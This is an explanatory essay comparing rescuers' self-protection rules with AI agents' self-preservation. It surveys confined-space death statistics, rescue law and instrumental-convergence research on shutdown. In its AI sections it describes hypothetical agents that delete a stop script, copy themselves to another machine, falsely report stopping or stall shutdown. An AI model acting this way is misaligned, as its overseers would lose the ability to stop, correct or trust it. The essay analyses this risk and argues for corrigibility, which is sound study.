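# Legitimate and dangerous self-preservation in helpful AI agents

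## Why rescuers protect themselves first, and why the same habit worries AI researchers

In artificial intelligence, self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a system running or unchanged. It became a subject of AI safety research because people now give AI systems long tasks to carry out alone, which go unfinished if the system stops partway. Some self-preservation is harmless and even useful, but some could put a system beyond the control of the people responsible for it. Emergency services face a related problem with rescuers, whom they train to protect themselves before helping anyone else. They have decades of rules and accident records on what that habit is good for.

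### The second person into the tank

*Enclosed Tank Cleaning* (2025), a bulletin from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes a typical accident. A worker entered a tank car to clean it and became unresponsive. His co-worker put on a full-face respirator, went in to help, and collapsed too. Two more men went in wearing respirators, found that they could not breathe, and got out. The first two died. Their employer had not tested the air. Vapour from leftover natural gasoline had displaced the oxygen in the tank, and the respirators filtered air but did not supply it.

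Safety officials call a place like this a confined space. The term covers tanks, silos, sewers, pits and other enclosures that have few openings and poor ventilation, and where nobody is supposed to work for long. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries involving confined spaces* (2020), 1,030 US workers died in such places from 2011 to 2018.

Trainers forbid a second worker to go in after one who has collapsed because whatever felled the first is usually still there, and usually invisible. Normal air is about 21% oxygen. *Worker Deaths in Confined Spaces* (1994), published by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, explains that below 17% the first sign is poorer night vision, which people seldom notice. Between 14% and 16% they tire quickly and lose coordination. Below 6% they lose consciousness rapidly and die within minutes. Hydrogen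 sulfide, a gas that rotting organic matter gives off, can paralyse the sense of smell, so a person can no longer detect his one warning. A would-be rescuer cannot count on feeling ill in time to turn back. If he collapses too, the crew outside must bring out two people with one fewer worker to help, and if he was the only witness, nobody calls for help.

The rule is against entering a confined space unprepared. OSHA tells employers to post a trained attendant outside for the whole job, arrange in advance how to summon a rescue service, and have procedures for stopping unauthorised people from attempting a rescue. If the worker wears a safety line, someone outside can sometimes pull him out without entering. *Work-related Traumatic Fatal Injuries Involving Confined Spaces* (Selman, 2019), a doctoral thesis from Curtin University in Australia, ranks the options by increasing difficulty and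 danger: the worker gets himself out, someone gets him out from outside, and only then does a rescuer enter.

OSHA's *Two employees die of asphyxia after falling into tank* describes an older accident, from May 1986, that shows both the mistake and the correct response. A man hosing down a tank of decomposed hog entrails passed out and fell in. A second man went in after him with no precautions and fainted as well. A co-worker fetched the foreman, who started up the outside ladder to help, then realised what had happened and called the emergency number. The fire department recovered two bodies. The foreman's restraint did not save either man, but there was no third victim, and the rescue was left to people equipped to attempt it.

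### The same rule on the road and in the water

Ambulance crews learn a version of the rule as the phrase "scene safe". Before approaching a patient, they look for traffic, fire, live wires, gas and violence. If they find a danger, they wait at a distance until police or firefighters have dealt with it, even when they can see the patient. In the United States, trainees say the words aloud at the start of practical examinations so that the check becomes a habit before they need it under pressure.

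Water safety instructors teach rescuers to reach for the swimmer with a pole or a towel first, then to throw something that floats, then to use a boat if there is one, and to swim out only as a last resort. A drowning person will grab whatever comes close and can push a rescuer under. Professional lifeguards do swim to casualties, but unlike bystanders, they train for it and carry a float to keep between themselves and the person they are helping. *Dying to help*, a study of Australian coastal waters, counted 67 fatal incidents involving bystander rescuers between July 2004 and June 2019, about four and a half a year. All but two were drownings.

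The confined-space rule applies to firefighters too. NIOSH's *Volunteer Fire Fighter Dies During Attempted Rescue of Utility Worker* (2011) describes a 51-year-old firefighter in New York who climbed into a sewer manhole behind his fire station to rescue a village worker. Low oxygen and sewer gas overcame him on the way down.

### How many of the dead were rescuers

Safety courses have long repeated that most people who die in confined spaces are would-be rescuers. The claim goes back to NIOSH's *Request for Assistance in Preventing Occupational Fatalities in Confined Spaces* (1986), an alert to employers, which put the share at "more than 60%". The alert describes eight incidents in which 16 people died, ten of them (62.5%) while attempting a rescue. That is close to the published figure, but NIOSH did not say it had derived the figure from these cases. Selman objects that the sample was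 very small and that NIOSH gave no criteria for choosing it.

Better counts give lower numbers. Anthony Suruda and colleagues, in *Deadly rescue* (1994), searched US death certificates for 1980 to 1988, found 903 deaths in 681 incidents, and estimated that about 25% of the dead had been attempting rescue. (Selman gives the total from the same study as 803, and the discrepancy is unexplained.) In 62 incidents that NIOSH had investigated on site, they found that 35 of the 97 dead (36%) were rescuers, and 31 of the 35 were co-workers of the person in trouble. NIOSH's own report on a larger, overlapping set of investigations gives nearly the same proportion, with 39 rescuers among 109 dead. Only four of the 39 were police, fire or other emergency personnel.

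At the low end, the trade magazine *Occupational Health & Safety* analyzed the national census of workplace deaths in *Fatal Occupational Injuries Involving Confined Spaces, 1997-2001* (2003) and found that 25 of the 458 people who died in confined spaces were rescuers. Fuller and Suruda's *Occupationally Related Hydrogen Sulfide Deaths in the United States* counted 19 rescuers among 80 people killed by hydrogen sulfide, and another 36 co-workers injured in rescue attempts.

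| Sample | Deaths | Rescuers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US cases in the 1986 alert | 16 | 10 | 63% | NIOSH |
| 62 US incidents investigated on site | 97 | 35 | 36% | *Deadly rescue* |
| 70 US incidents investigated on site, 1983–1993 | 109 | 39 | 36% | NIOSH |
| US death certificates, 1980–1988 | 903 | estimate | about 25% | *Deadly rescue* |
| US hydrogen sulfide deaths, 1984–1994 | 80 | 19 | 24% | Fuller and Suruda |
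| Quebec, 1998–2011 | 40 | 6 | 15% | Selman |
| US census of workplace deaths, 1997–2001 | 458 | 25 | 5.5% | Occupational Health & Safety |
| Australia, 2000–2012 | 59 | 2 | 3% | Selman |

Much of the spread comes from which deaths each researcher counted. NIOSH investigated a selection of incidents in which accidents with several deaths were overrepresented. They made up 25 of its 70 investigations, but only 72 of the 585 incidents in its national tally of death certificates for 1980 to 1989. When a rescuer dies, someone else has usually died too, so a sample with a larger share of these accidents will include a larger share of rescuers. The type of hazard matters as well. All but one of the 35 rescuers in the investigated incidents died from bad air, while the national tally also included workers buried by grain or crushed by machinery, accidents in which a second death is less likely.

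Rescuer deaths are hard to count because death certificates seldom state what the victim was doing. In the census, the official activity code for rescue identified only 15 deaths, and reading the written descriptions raised the count to 25. Even that may be too low, because many of these accidents have no witnesses. But assuming that the second victim in an accident was always a rescuer would make the count too high, since two people can go in together to work.

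Even the 25% figure is uncertain. In NIOSH's tally for 1980 to 1989, 670 people died in 585 incidents. If one victim in each incident went in to work and all the others went in after him, 85 of the dead were rescuers, or 13%, plus any who died reaching someone who survived. The two counts cannot have used the same criteria, since the later one covers an extra year but has fewer deaths. The evidence indicates that rescuers are a minority of confined-space deaths overall, and a large minority of those caused by hazardous air.

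These percentages don't measure how dangerous it is to go in, because hardly anyone records how many people attempt a rescue and come out unharmed. Selman cites an early NIOSH review in which would-be rescuers were hurt or killed in 76% of attempts, but it drew on accident reports, which leave out most rescues that went well. Some fatal attempts also succeed. In one of the 1986 cases, two men pulled a third from a tank at a gas well and then died in it, and the census analysis counts 13 rescuers who died while saving someone else. The case for the rule therefore rests less on the famous statistic than on what bad air does to people and on the safer method available to anyone who has prepared one.

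### The same reasoning in a machine

Rescuers protect themselves first because they can't help anyone if they die. An AI system likewise can't finish its task if it stops running, and researchers worry that a capable system might therefore act to keep itself running.

An AI *agent* uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. It might edit files, run programs, send messages or place orders. Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records to a new database overnight, and an engineer sees something odd and sends a command to stop it. If training has made the agent care about moving the records and little else, it now has a reason to keep that command from working. This reason comes from the task and doesn't require a fear of death. Almost any task would give an agent the same reason, so researchers expect it in agents with very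 different goals, a thesis they call instrumental convergence.

*Self-preservation* means any behaviour that keeps an agent working or unchanged, whatever the reason. An agent that saves its progress in case of a crash is preserving itself, and so is one that avoids filling up the memory of the computer it runs on. Most principals would want both. The definition includes "unchanged" because retraining an agent can stop it from pursuing a goal, just as switching it off can.

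*Shutdown resistance* is the narrower and more worrying kind of self-preservation, directed against an order or mechanism that would switch the agent off. In the example, the agent might delete the engineer's stop script, start a second copy of itself on another machine, or falsely report that it has stopped. A *corrigible* agent, by contrast, accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by those entitled to order them. It can still object, perhaps by warning the engineer that half the records are now in one place and half in the other and suggesting a ten-minute wait, but it stops when the engineer repeats the order. The order must come from someone entitled to give it, because an agent that stopped for anybody would be easy to sabotage.

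Like the foreman on the ladder, the agent in the example can reason that it is no use to anyone once it is out of action. For the foreman, who was avoiding poisonous air, that was a reason to pass the task to the fire department. The agent would use the same reasoning to keep the task and avoid its own principal's decision to take it away. In that respect the agent is closer to the colleague who climbed in without precautions, since neither will leave the job to someone else.

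The distinction is harder to draw in practice than in constructed examples. An agent that copies its files to a second server before maintenance may be making a sensible backup or preparing to survive a shutdown, and the copying looks the same either way. The rescuer's rule is acceptable partly because it helps casualties, but also because her own life matters and because other people wrote the rule and can enforce it. Whether anything comparable is true of an AI agent, or could be, is open to dispute.

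## Survival as a means and survival as an end

An agent seeks an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve something else, and a *final goal* for its own sake. Most people, for example, want money as an instrumental goal and their children's happiness as a final goal. Survival can be either kind. When an AI agent seeks survival instrumentally, it also matters whose purpose that serves.

The agent that moves a company's customer records overnight might keep itself running as a means to what its principal wants. The company wants the records moved, so the agent saves its progress and restarts after a fault. If the company cancels the job, the agent no longer has that reason to keep running, so it stops.

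The agent might also keep itself running as a means to a goal that it holds against its principal's wishes. In this case, the engineer has ordered it to stop, but it carries on because the records won't be moved otherwise. This can happen without any change in the agent. A goal that matched the company's wishes at midnight can conflict with them at two in the morning because the company has changed its mind.

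Survival might also be one of the agent's final goals. Such an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown even after it had moved the last record.

| Why the agent stays on | The principal cancels the task | Another system takes the task over | The task is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to what the principal wants | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| As a means to a goal held against the principal's wishes | Resists | May stop, if it expects the other system to succeed | Stops |
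| As a final goal | Resists | Resists | Resists |

These are pure cases, and a real agent could have several reasons at once. On a night when nobody tries to stop them, all three agents behave alike. To learn an agent's motive, experimenters therefore have to change the circumstances, for example by announcing a shutdown only after the task is finished.

An agent whose self-preservation is purely instrumental can still do harm. The classic worry in AI safety is about an agent that has no wish to live but disables a stop command so that it can finish its work. A rule against pursuing self-preservation as an end in itself, like the one OpenAI has written for its models, needs other rules alongside it to cover this case.

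Developers can't simply remove instrumental goals, because some are useful. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats such goals as features to manage rather than failures to eliminate. Chin similarly argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, but that a persistent agent goes wrong if it treats an order to stop as another setback to overcome.

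### Protecting doctors for their future patients

Medical ethics includes a developed account of survival as a means to other people's good. Opinion 8.3 of the American Medical Association's code of ethics obliges doctors to provide urgent care in a disaster, even at greater than usual risk to their own safety, health or life. Because "the physician workforce is not an unlimited resource", it also obliges them to weigh the risks of treating individual patients against the need to be available for patients later on.

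So a doctor may sometimes hold back as part of her duty. Suppose she could enter a damaged building to treat one man while her hospital expects two hundred casualties by evening. Under the opinion, she has to consider the two hundred as well as the one. The opinion contains no formula for weighing them, but it rules out holding back every time. A hospital that kept all its doctors away from danger would keep them safe but would not help any patients.

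The same reasoning appears in rules for rationing scarce treatment. In March 2020, *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, by Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, recommended that tests, protective equipment, intensive care beds, ventilators, treatments and vaccines go first to front-line health workers and others who keep critical infrastructure running. Priority was especially important for workers at high risk of infection whose training makes them hard to replace. The paper gave these groups priority "not because they are somehow more worthy, but because of their instrumental value". If doctors and nurses fall ill, more patients die, including those without Covid-19.

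The argument is stronger for some resources than for others. A good mask lets a nurse go to work the next day, but one who needs a ventilator may not return for months. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge this doubt and give two further reasons for putting her first. Doing so recognises the risk she took, and it may discourage other staff from staying at home. The first reason does not depend on any benefit to future patients. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker*, a study of public attitudes to intensive care priorities, participants gave moderate support to putting exposed health workers first so that they could save more people, but little support to doing so out of gratitude.

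Usefulness can also be interpreted broadly or narrowly. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of pandemic guidelines, found three that recommended priority for clinical staff. The British Medical Association's version extended it to people who maintain infrastructure, produce medicines or do administrative work. According to one of the policies in *Simulating crisis triage*, a study of ventilator rules, instrumental value is subjective and can let in judgements of social worth. Emanuel and colleagues warn that nobody should use the priority to move wealthy, famous or politically powerful people ahead of medical staff. This had already happened with tests, and they expected such abuses to destroy trust in the whole scheme.

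Almost anyone who wants to be saved can claim that others need them. Hospitals deal with this by having someone other than the patient apply the rules for allocating scarce treatment, so a surgeon who needs the last ventilator doesn't decide whether she gets it. An AI agent that disables a stop command because it considers its work too important to interrupt has judged its own usefulness and acted on that judgment.

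### The argument from instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, become more efficient and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) used chess to illustrate the argument about survival. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when switched off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could easily explain this to friends, but that adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted at him about it.

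The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some things, he argued, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosopher who doubts that the argument supports fears of human extinction, applies the thesis to survival in three steps:

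1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent improves its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

The claim that survival helps with most goals has some mathematical support. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state gives a fixed reward. A *reward function* lists those rewards, and an *optimal policy* is a way of choosing moves that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. They asked how often the optimal policy avoids that state across different reward functions.

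Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is "off", and the states give 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step in some order. An agent that maximises its long-run average will settle in the state that gives 4. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, six put the 4 on "off", so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters. With a thousand states to settle in, it would avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of a thousand. The agent doesn't have to value being on to avoid shutdown, because "off" is only one of the many states that could have the highest reward.

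Turner and colleagues considered every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. They proved that, for any reward function, at least half of the shuffled versions make it optimal for long-run average reward to avoid the shutdown state, as long as the agent can settle somewhere else. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters for one toy environment. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

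The theorem has limits, most of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to optimal policies in finite models, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It also counts every shuffled version of a reward function equally, whereas designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power, although they expected their main conclusions to hold more widely.

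Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the use of state counts to predict behaviour. In his thought experiment, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem makes entering it optimal for most reward functions. If that result predicted what agents would do, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI safe. One could object that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as shutdown under another name, but anyone who says this has conceded that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

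He also objects that the shuffled versions of an agent's rewards describe other agents. If an agent's actual rewards favour shutdown, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those rewards would have favoured staying on. A defender can answer that developers don't know exactly which goals training has produced, so it matters if most of the possible goals favour staying on. That answer depends on how likely each goal is, which the theorem doesn't establish.

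The theorem supports the claim that survival is useful for many goals. It can't show that agents will therefore pursue survival, because it is about optimal policies, which by definition do whatever yields the most reward. A trained agent may not resemble an optimal policy, and Turner has since argued that trained systems don't in general optimise the reward used to train them.

### Agents with more than one goal

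Thorstad's main objection is that an agent won't necessarily seek survival just because survival would help it achieve a goal. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI agent may also have several goals, and something that serves one of them may work against the rest.

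Some of those goals may count directly against survival. An agent that gives weight to what people want has a reason to let them switch it off when they want to. Thorstad says the argument works only if its defenders can show that self-preservation serves an agent's goals taken together, which requires saying what the goals are and how much each one matters.

The best reply is that an agent with many goals still has to choose, and on balance it will usually prefer to continue. Thorstad's own account of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley helps support this. Thornley (2024) considered an agent that knows somebody may press its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He assumed that it has consistent preferences, looks ahead, and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions,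 if the agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed, it will reliably make a press less likely.

The preference can be slight, and it can combine any number of goals, so adding good goals is not enough. Kindness itself gives an agent a reason to keep running if it expects to do kind things tomorrow. Thorstad does not rob the bank because doing so would violate things he cares about, and having many goals would not stop him if none of them concerned theft. Similarly, an agent needs a goal that deleting the engineer's stop script would violate if it is to leave the script alone.

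Thorstad thinks many agents will have a reason to stop when asked. He compares them to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but would rather drop them once told to. An agent might similarly prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once its principal has asked. Such an agent cares whether it has tampered with the shutdown button after a request, so one of Thornley's assumptions doesn't hold for it. The request also gives the agent information. If an engineer wants a migration stopped, something may be wrong with the migration, and an agent that cares about the result should then expect less benefit from continuing.

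That second point can fail in an important case, when the agent is convinced that it knows better than the engineer. Such an agent will learn little from the order, and if its only reason to stop is that the engineer might be right, it won't stop. An agent that gives weight to the order itself still has a reason to stop.

The disagreement is therefore about whether training will produce a strong enough regard for orders to stop, and whether that regard will hold in situations training didn't cover. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed the second question in 2023. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits what it saw in training. Under this assumption, training doesn't limit what the agent values in new situations, so the counting argument applies there in full and the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

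Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. He argues that current AI systems apply general lessons to new cases, much as someone who comes across an unattended albino snake knows not to steal it without a separate lesson on albino snakes. These systems do generalise, often well. But an agent that has learned to get round every obstacle to its task might also apply that lesson to a stop command, and the snake example can't show which lesson an agent will follow when two conflict.

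He also argues that "agents will avoid shutdown" is too weak a conclusion. His opponents need to show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. A catastrophe would badly set back most goals, so an agent would need strange goals, or a strange balance among them, to continue.

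This is a good objection to a quick argument for extinction risk from AI, but it is much weaker against the claim that instrumental self-preservation can be dangerous to a principal. An agent with quite ordinary goals could delete a stop script and corrupt a company's customer records, which would be serious harm even though it doesn't threaten humanity. Thorstad himself expects few sceptics to deny that some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.

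*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the view that human override hinders almost any goal. It treats this as an incentive to avoid override, but similarly leaves open whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as a setback at all. The argument from instrumental convergence gives developers a reason to expect pressure towards shutdown resistance and to look for it. They have to test a particular system to find out how strong the pressure is and what else in the system opposes it.

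### How a means can become an end in training

Training can accidentally turn a means into an end, so survival could become a final goal even though few developers would intend it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the problem with an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that has mistaken the means for the end would keep cooking vegetables.

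Developers often train agents on a *proxy reward*, an estimate of what people want. In a common method, people compare pairs of short episodes and say which they prefer, and a program estimates the reward for each situation that would explain their choices. But people favour situations they expect to lead to something good, and the program assigns reward to those situations as if they were good in themselves.

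Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. At every step the agent chooses to move or to stay. In the common state it earns nothing, and an attempt to move succeeds with only a small probability, here 1 in 100. A successful move takes it to the means state, where it loses 1 point. Moving from there always takes it to the end state, where it gains a large reward, here 20 points, before returning to the common state. The agent can stay in the means state indefinitely, but it can't stay in the end state.

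An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. A round therefore averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst is to stay at the means and lose a point on every step.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct except at the means, where it gives 1 point instead of taking one away. That is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the end. The agent that always moves earns 20 + 1 = 21 proxy points per round, or about 0.21 per step. The agent that stays at the means earns 1 per step, nearly five times as much.

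| Behaviour | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moving on towards the end | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Staying at the means | 1 | −1 |
| Staying in the common state | 0 | 0 |

Training that maximises the proxy will therefore produce the worst possible behaviour. In this example, staying at the means becomes the better choice once the proxy reward there exceeds about 0.2 points, or 1% of the reward at the end. Such a small reward is enough because the agent receives it on every step, while it can rarely get back to the end.

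The general result uses a distinction between the *reward* of a state, which is what the agent earns there, and its *value*, which also counts what it can expect to earn afterwards. With the numbers above, being at the means has a value 18.6 points higher than being in the common state, because the 20 points are one move away. Marklund and colleagues describe a proxy that blends the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

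Here β is the degree of confusion between means and ends, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. They proved that however small β is, the policy that maximises the proxy in the example can stay at the means forever if the reward at the end is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. With a reward of 20 and a chance of 1 in 100, a β just over 0.06 is enough. They also proved that the common training method can produce β = 1 if people compare single moves and judge them by where they lead.

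The three-state example is much simpler than a real agent's situation, and an agent that doesn't fully maximise its proxy might not get stuck. But something similar has happened in practice. Marklund and colleagues point to earlier experiments with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a proxy reward learned from human judgements, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Reaching the top had looked like progress to the people judging it, and finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the proxy reward.

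Marklund and colleagues apply this to shutdown, by argument and without an experiment. Suppose that people want an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are a means to that end, but a proxy that confuses means with ends will reward the steps themselves. The agent can keep earning this reward until it shuts down, so it has a reason never to finish. It might spend hours closing files, saving its work and reporting that shutdown is under way. Marklund and colleagues distinguish this from the usual worry, in which an agent stays on because that helps it achieve some other goal.

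They describe this as an agent treating self-preservation as an end in itself. Strictly, the agent values the steps towards shutdown, and stays on so that it can keep taking them. A purer case would arise if the people judging an agent in training favoured versions that stayed online because they expected those versions to get more work done. The judges would value being online only as a means to finished work, but a proxy that rewarded it even slightly could favour an agent that stayed on and finished nothing. That agent would be no more willing to stop if another system took over its task, because the task would no longer be its reason for running.

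## What rescuers may refuse to risk, and whether an AI has a similar claim

A doctor might stay out of a damaged building because her other patients need her. Most people would say she is also entitled to stay out for her own sake. Laws on rescue and dangerous work reflect both reasons. An AI agent can clearly share the first reason, which rests on its usefulness to others. Whether it could share the second depends on whether it has any welfare of its own, which people dispute.

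### Where the duty to help ends

In common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, people generally have no legal duty to rescue strangers. According to Relias Media's *Good Samaritan Statute*, an article for emergency doctors, a passer-by has to help only if she caused the emergency or has a special relationship with the victim, as a parent has with a child. Otherwise, she could legally watch a stranger drown in shallow water. If she does help, she must take reasonable care, and she may have to pay damages if her carelessness makes things worse. US state laws protect helpers to varying degrees.

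France, Germany and the US state of Vermont can punish strangers for failing to help, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar rule for ships' masters. All four rules limit the duty when helping would endanger the helper. The French government quoted its country's rule in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house. Vermont's rule, *Emergency medical care*, has been in force since 1968. Halog's *(No) Help in Sight*, a paper about ships without crews, quotes the maritime rule.

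| Rule | Words that limit the duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| French Penal Code, article 223-6 | "sans risque pour lui ou pour les tiers" (without risk to himself or to others) | Five years in prison and a fine of €75,000 |
| German Criminal Code, section 323c | "without substantial danger to that person" | One year in prison or a fine |
| Vermont Statutes, title 12, section 519 | "without danger or peril to himself or herself" | A fine of $100 |
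| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, article 98 | "without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers" | Left to the country whose flag the ship flies |

Read literally, the French and Vermont rules excuse a bystander from taking any risk. The German and maritime rules can require a rescuer to take some risk, because they make an exception only for substantial or serious danger. German law also limits a bystander's duty to what people can reasonably expect of her in the circumstances.

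The duty to rescue has limits besides danger to the helper. In Germany and Vermont, it gives way to other important duties, so a nurse alone on a ward at night need not leave her patients to help at a car crash. In Vermont, it also ends if someone else is already giving the help the victim needs.

A bystander who can't safely give one kind of help may still have to give another. Article 223-6 covers both acting in person and calling for help. The French government's answer cites a 2013 ruling by the country's highest criminal court that a bystander must do both if necessary. A man who can't swim may stay on the bank, but he has to call the emergency services and throw a rope if there is one beside him. Water safety instructors teach much the same order of action.

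Halog argues that the maritime duty to rescue also requires masters to keep rescue equipment in order and train their crews beforehand, because the duty would mean little if ships could sail without any means of carrying out a rescue. On this view, a master who finds a rescue too dangerous only because he never bought the equipment has already failed in his duty.

### Refusing dangerous work

Employees have a different protection, because their employer can order them into danger. Under section 43 of Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act, a worker may refuse a task if she "has reason to believe" that equipment, the state of the workplace or violence is likely to endanger her. She may also refuse because equipment would endanger a colleague.

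The Government of Ontario's guide *The right to refuse work* describes what happens after a worker refuses. She immediately tells her supervisor, who investigates with her and a workers' representative present. She waits in a safe place near her workstation and stays available for questions. If she still has reasonable grounds to think the work is unsafe, she can keep refusing, and a government inspector then investigates and gives a written decision. If the inspector finds no danger, the worker is expected to return to work. In the meantime, her employer may ask someone else to do the job but must tell that person that she refused and why. The employer may not punish her for using the procedure.

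A worker who refuses unsafe work doesn't have to be right about the danger. An older version of the guide, the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *The Right to Refuse Work*, gives the example of a worker whose colleagues have told her that a lift truck's brakes sometimes fail. That gives her reasonable grounds to refuse, even if the brakes turn out to be sound. Legislators can protect honest mistakes like hers because they usually do little harm. She has withdrawn only her own labour, and the truck stands idle until somebody checks it.

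### People whose job is the danger

Section 43 gives much less protection to police officers, firefighters, prison staff and people who work in hospitals, ambulance services and similar places. They can't refuse work when the danger is "inherent in the worker's work" or a normal condition of the job, or when refusing "would directly endanger the life, health or safety of another person". These limits also apply to people who run a hospital's laundry, kitchen or power plant, since patients depend on them too.

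The Ministry of Labour's examples show where the line falls:

| Worker | May not refuse | May refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | To intervene in a robbery because the suspect is armed | To start a routine patrol in a car with defective brakes |
| Prison officer | To enter a corridor where inmates are fighting | To train with emergency equipment that the officer judges unsafe |
| Firefighter | A dangerous task during an emergency | To handle badly stored chemicals at the fire station |
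| Laboratory technologist | To handle a blood sample from a patient with an infectious disease, as part of regular work | To test for a highly infectious virus without proper protective equipment |

In each pair, the worker must accept the danger that comes with the job, but not the one the employer could have removed. An Ontario hospital worker relied on this difference during the outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease. *My Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a guide from the Ontario Nurses' Association, recounts that her employer asked her to care for a SARS patient although nobody had fitted her with the N95 respirator that the rules required. Some risk of infection was part of her job, but working without the available protection was not, and she refused. The ministry upheld her refusal and ordered that she not be required to care for such a patient until she had a respirator that fitted.

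German criminal law has a similar restriction, though it concerns punishment rather than work. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code covers someone who breaks the law to escape a danger to life, limb or liberty that he can't avoid in any other way. Suppose a man running from a fire knocks another person down on the stairs and breaks her arm. His act is still unlawful, but under section 35 he "acts without guilt" and goes unpunished. This excuse doesn't cover someone who could be expected to accept the danger, either because he caused it or because he has "a special legal relationship" that requires him to face it, as a firefighter on duty does. A court can't reduce the firefighter's sentence on the ground that he was escaping danger, though it may do so for someone who should have accepted the danger for another reason, such as having caused it.

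There is good reason to treat the firefighter differently, because he chose the job, his employer trains, equips and pays him for it, and other people rely on him. The foreman who stopped on the ladder outside a tank could leave the rescue to the fire department only because firefighters are less free to leave it to someone else. Firefighters still don't have to accept every risk. People disagree about how much risk rescuers must accept, sometimes in court, as when prosecutors charge a police officer who held back.

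### A claim to life and the value of being available

A rescuer could be permitted to hold back for two separate reasons. The first is her claim to her own life, which other people may not use up as they please. The second is the value of keeping her available for people who will need her later. These reasons are easy to confuse because they often support the same decision.

The rules for bystanders make sense only if they rest on a claim to life. The French limit protects a retired man who will never rescue anybody just as much as it protects a paramedic. The German excuse extends to someone who acts to save a relative or another person close to him, regardless of usefulness to the public. By contrast, the American Medical Association's rule that doctors should weigh their availability to future patients is mainly about usefulness. The exception for a nurse who would have to desert her ward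 is also about usefulness, in a small way.

Trained rescuers show that the two grounds can conflict. A firefighter will probably save more people in future than a passer-by will, so if only availability mattered, she should have more freedom to hold back. The law gives her less, because by taking the job she accepted some dangers that a bystander may decline. Her availability still matters, but protecting it is mostly her service's responsibility, through decisions about when to send her in and with what equipment. It doesn't entitle her to hold back on her own initiative so that she can fight a more important fire later.

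The grounds for refusing risk also end in different ways. If a fire service decides it no longer needs a particular firefighter, her availability has no further value to it, but her claim to life is unaffected. She can give up some of that claim by volunteering for a dangerous rescue, but her employer can't take it away by making her redundant.

### What an AI agent shares with a rescuer

Like a rescuer, an AI agent can refuse some risks in order to stay available to help, but only while the people it works for want it available. Once they no longer do, it has no claim to stay available.

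Staying available to help others is also usually a weaker reason for software to protect itself than for people to do so. Training a replacement for a surgeon takes many years. If an agent stops, its operator can often start another copy from the same files within minutes, and saved progress may make even that delay unimportant. An agent that calls itself indispensable has to explain why a new copy could not replace it. There are exceptions, such as an agent partway through an operation that no other copy could safely take over, but the agent should respond to that by warning the operator.

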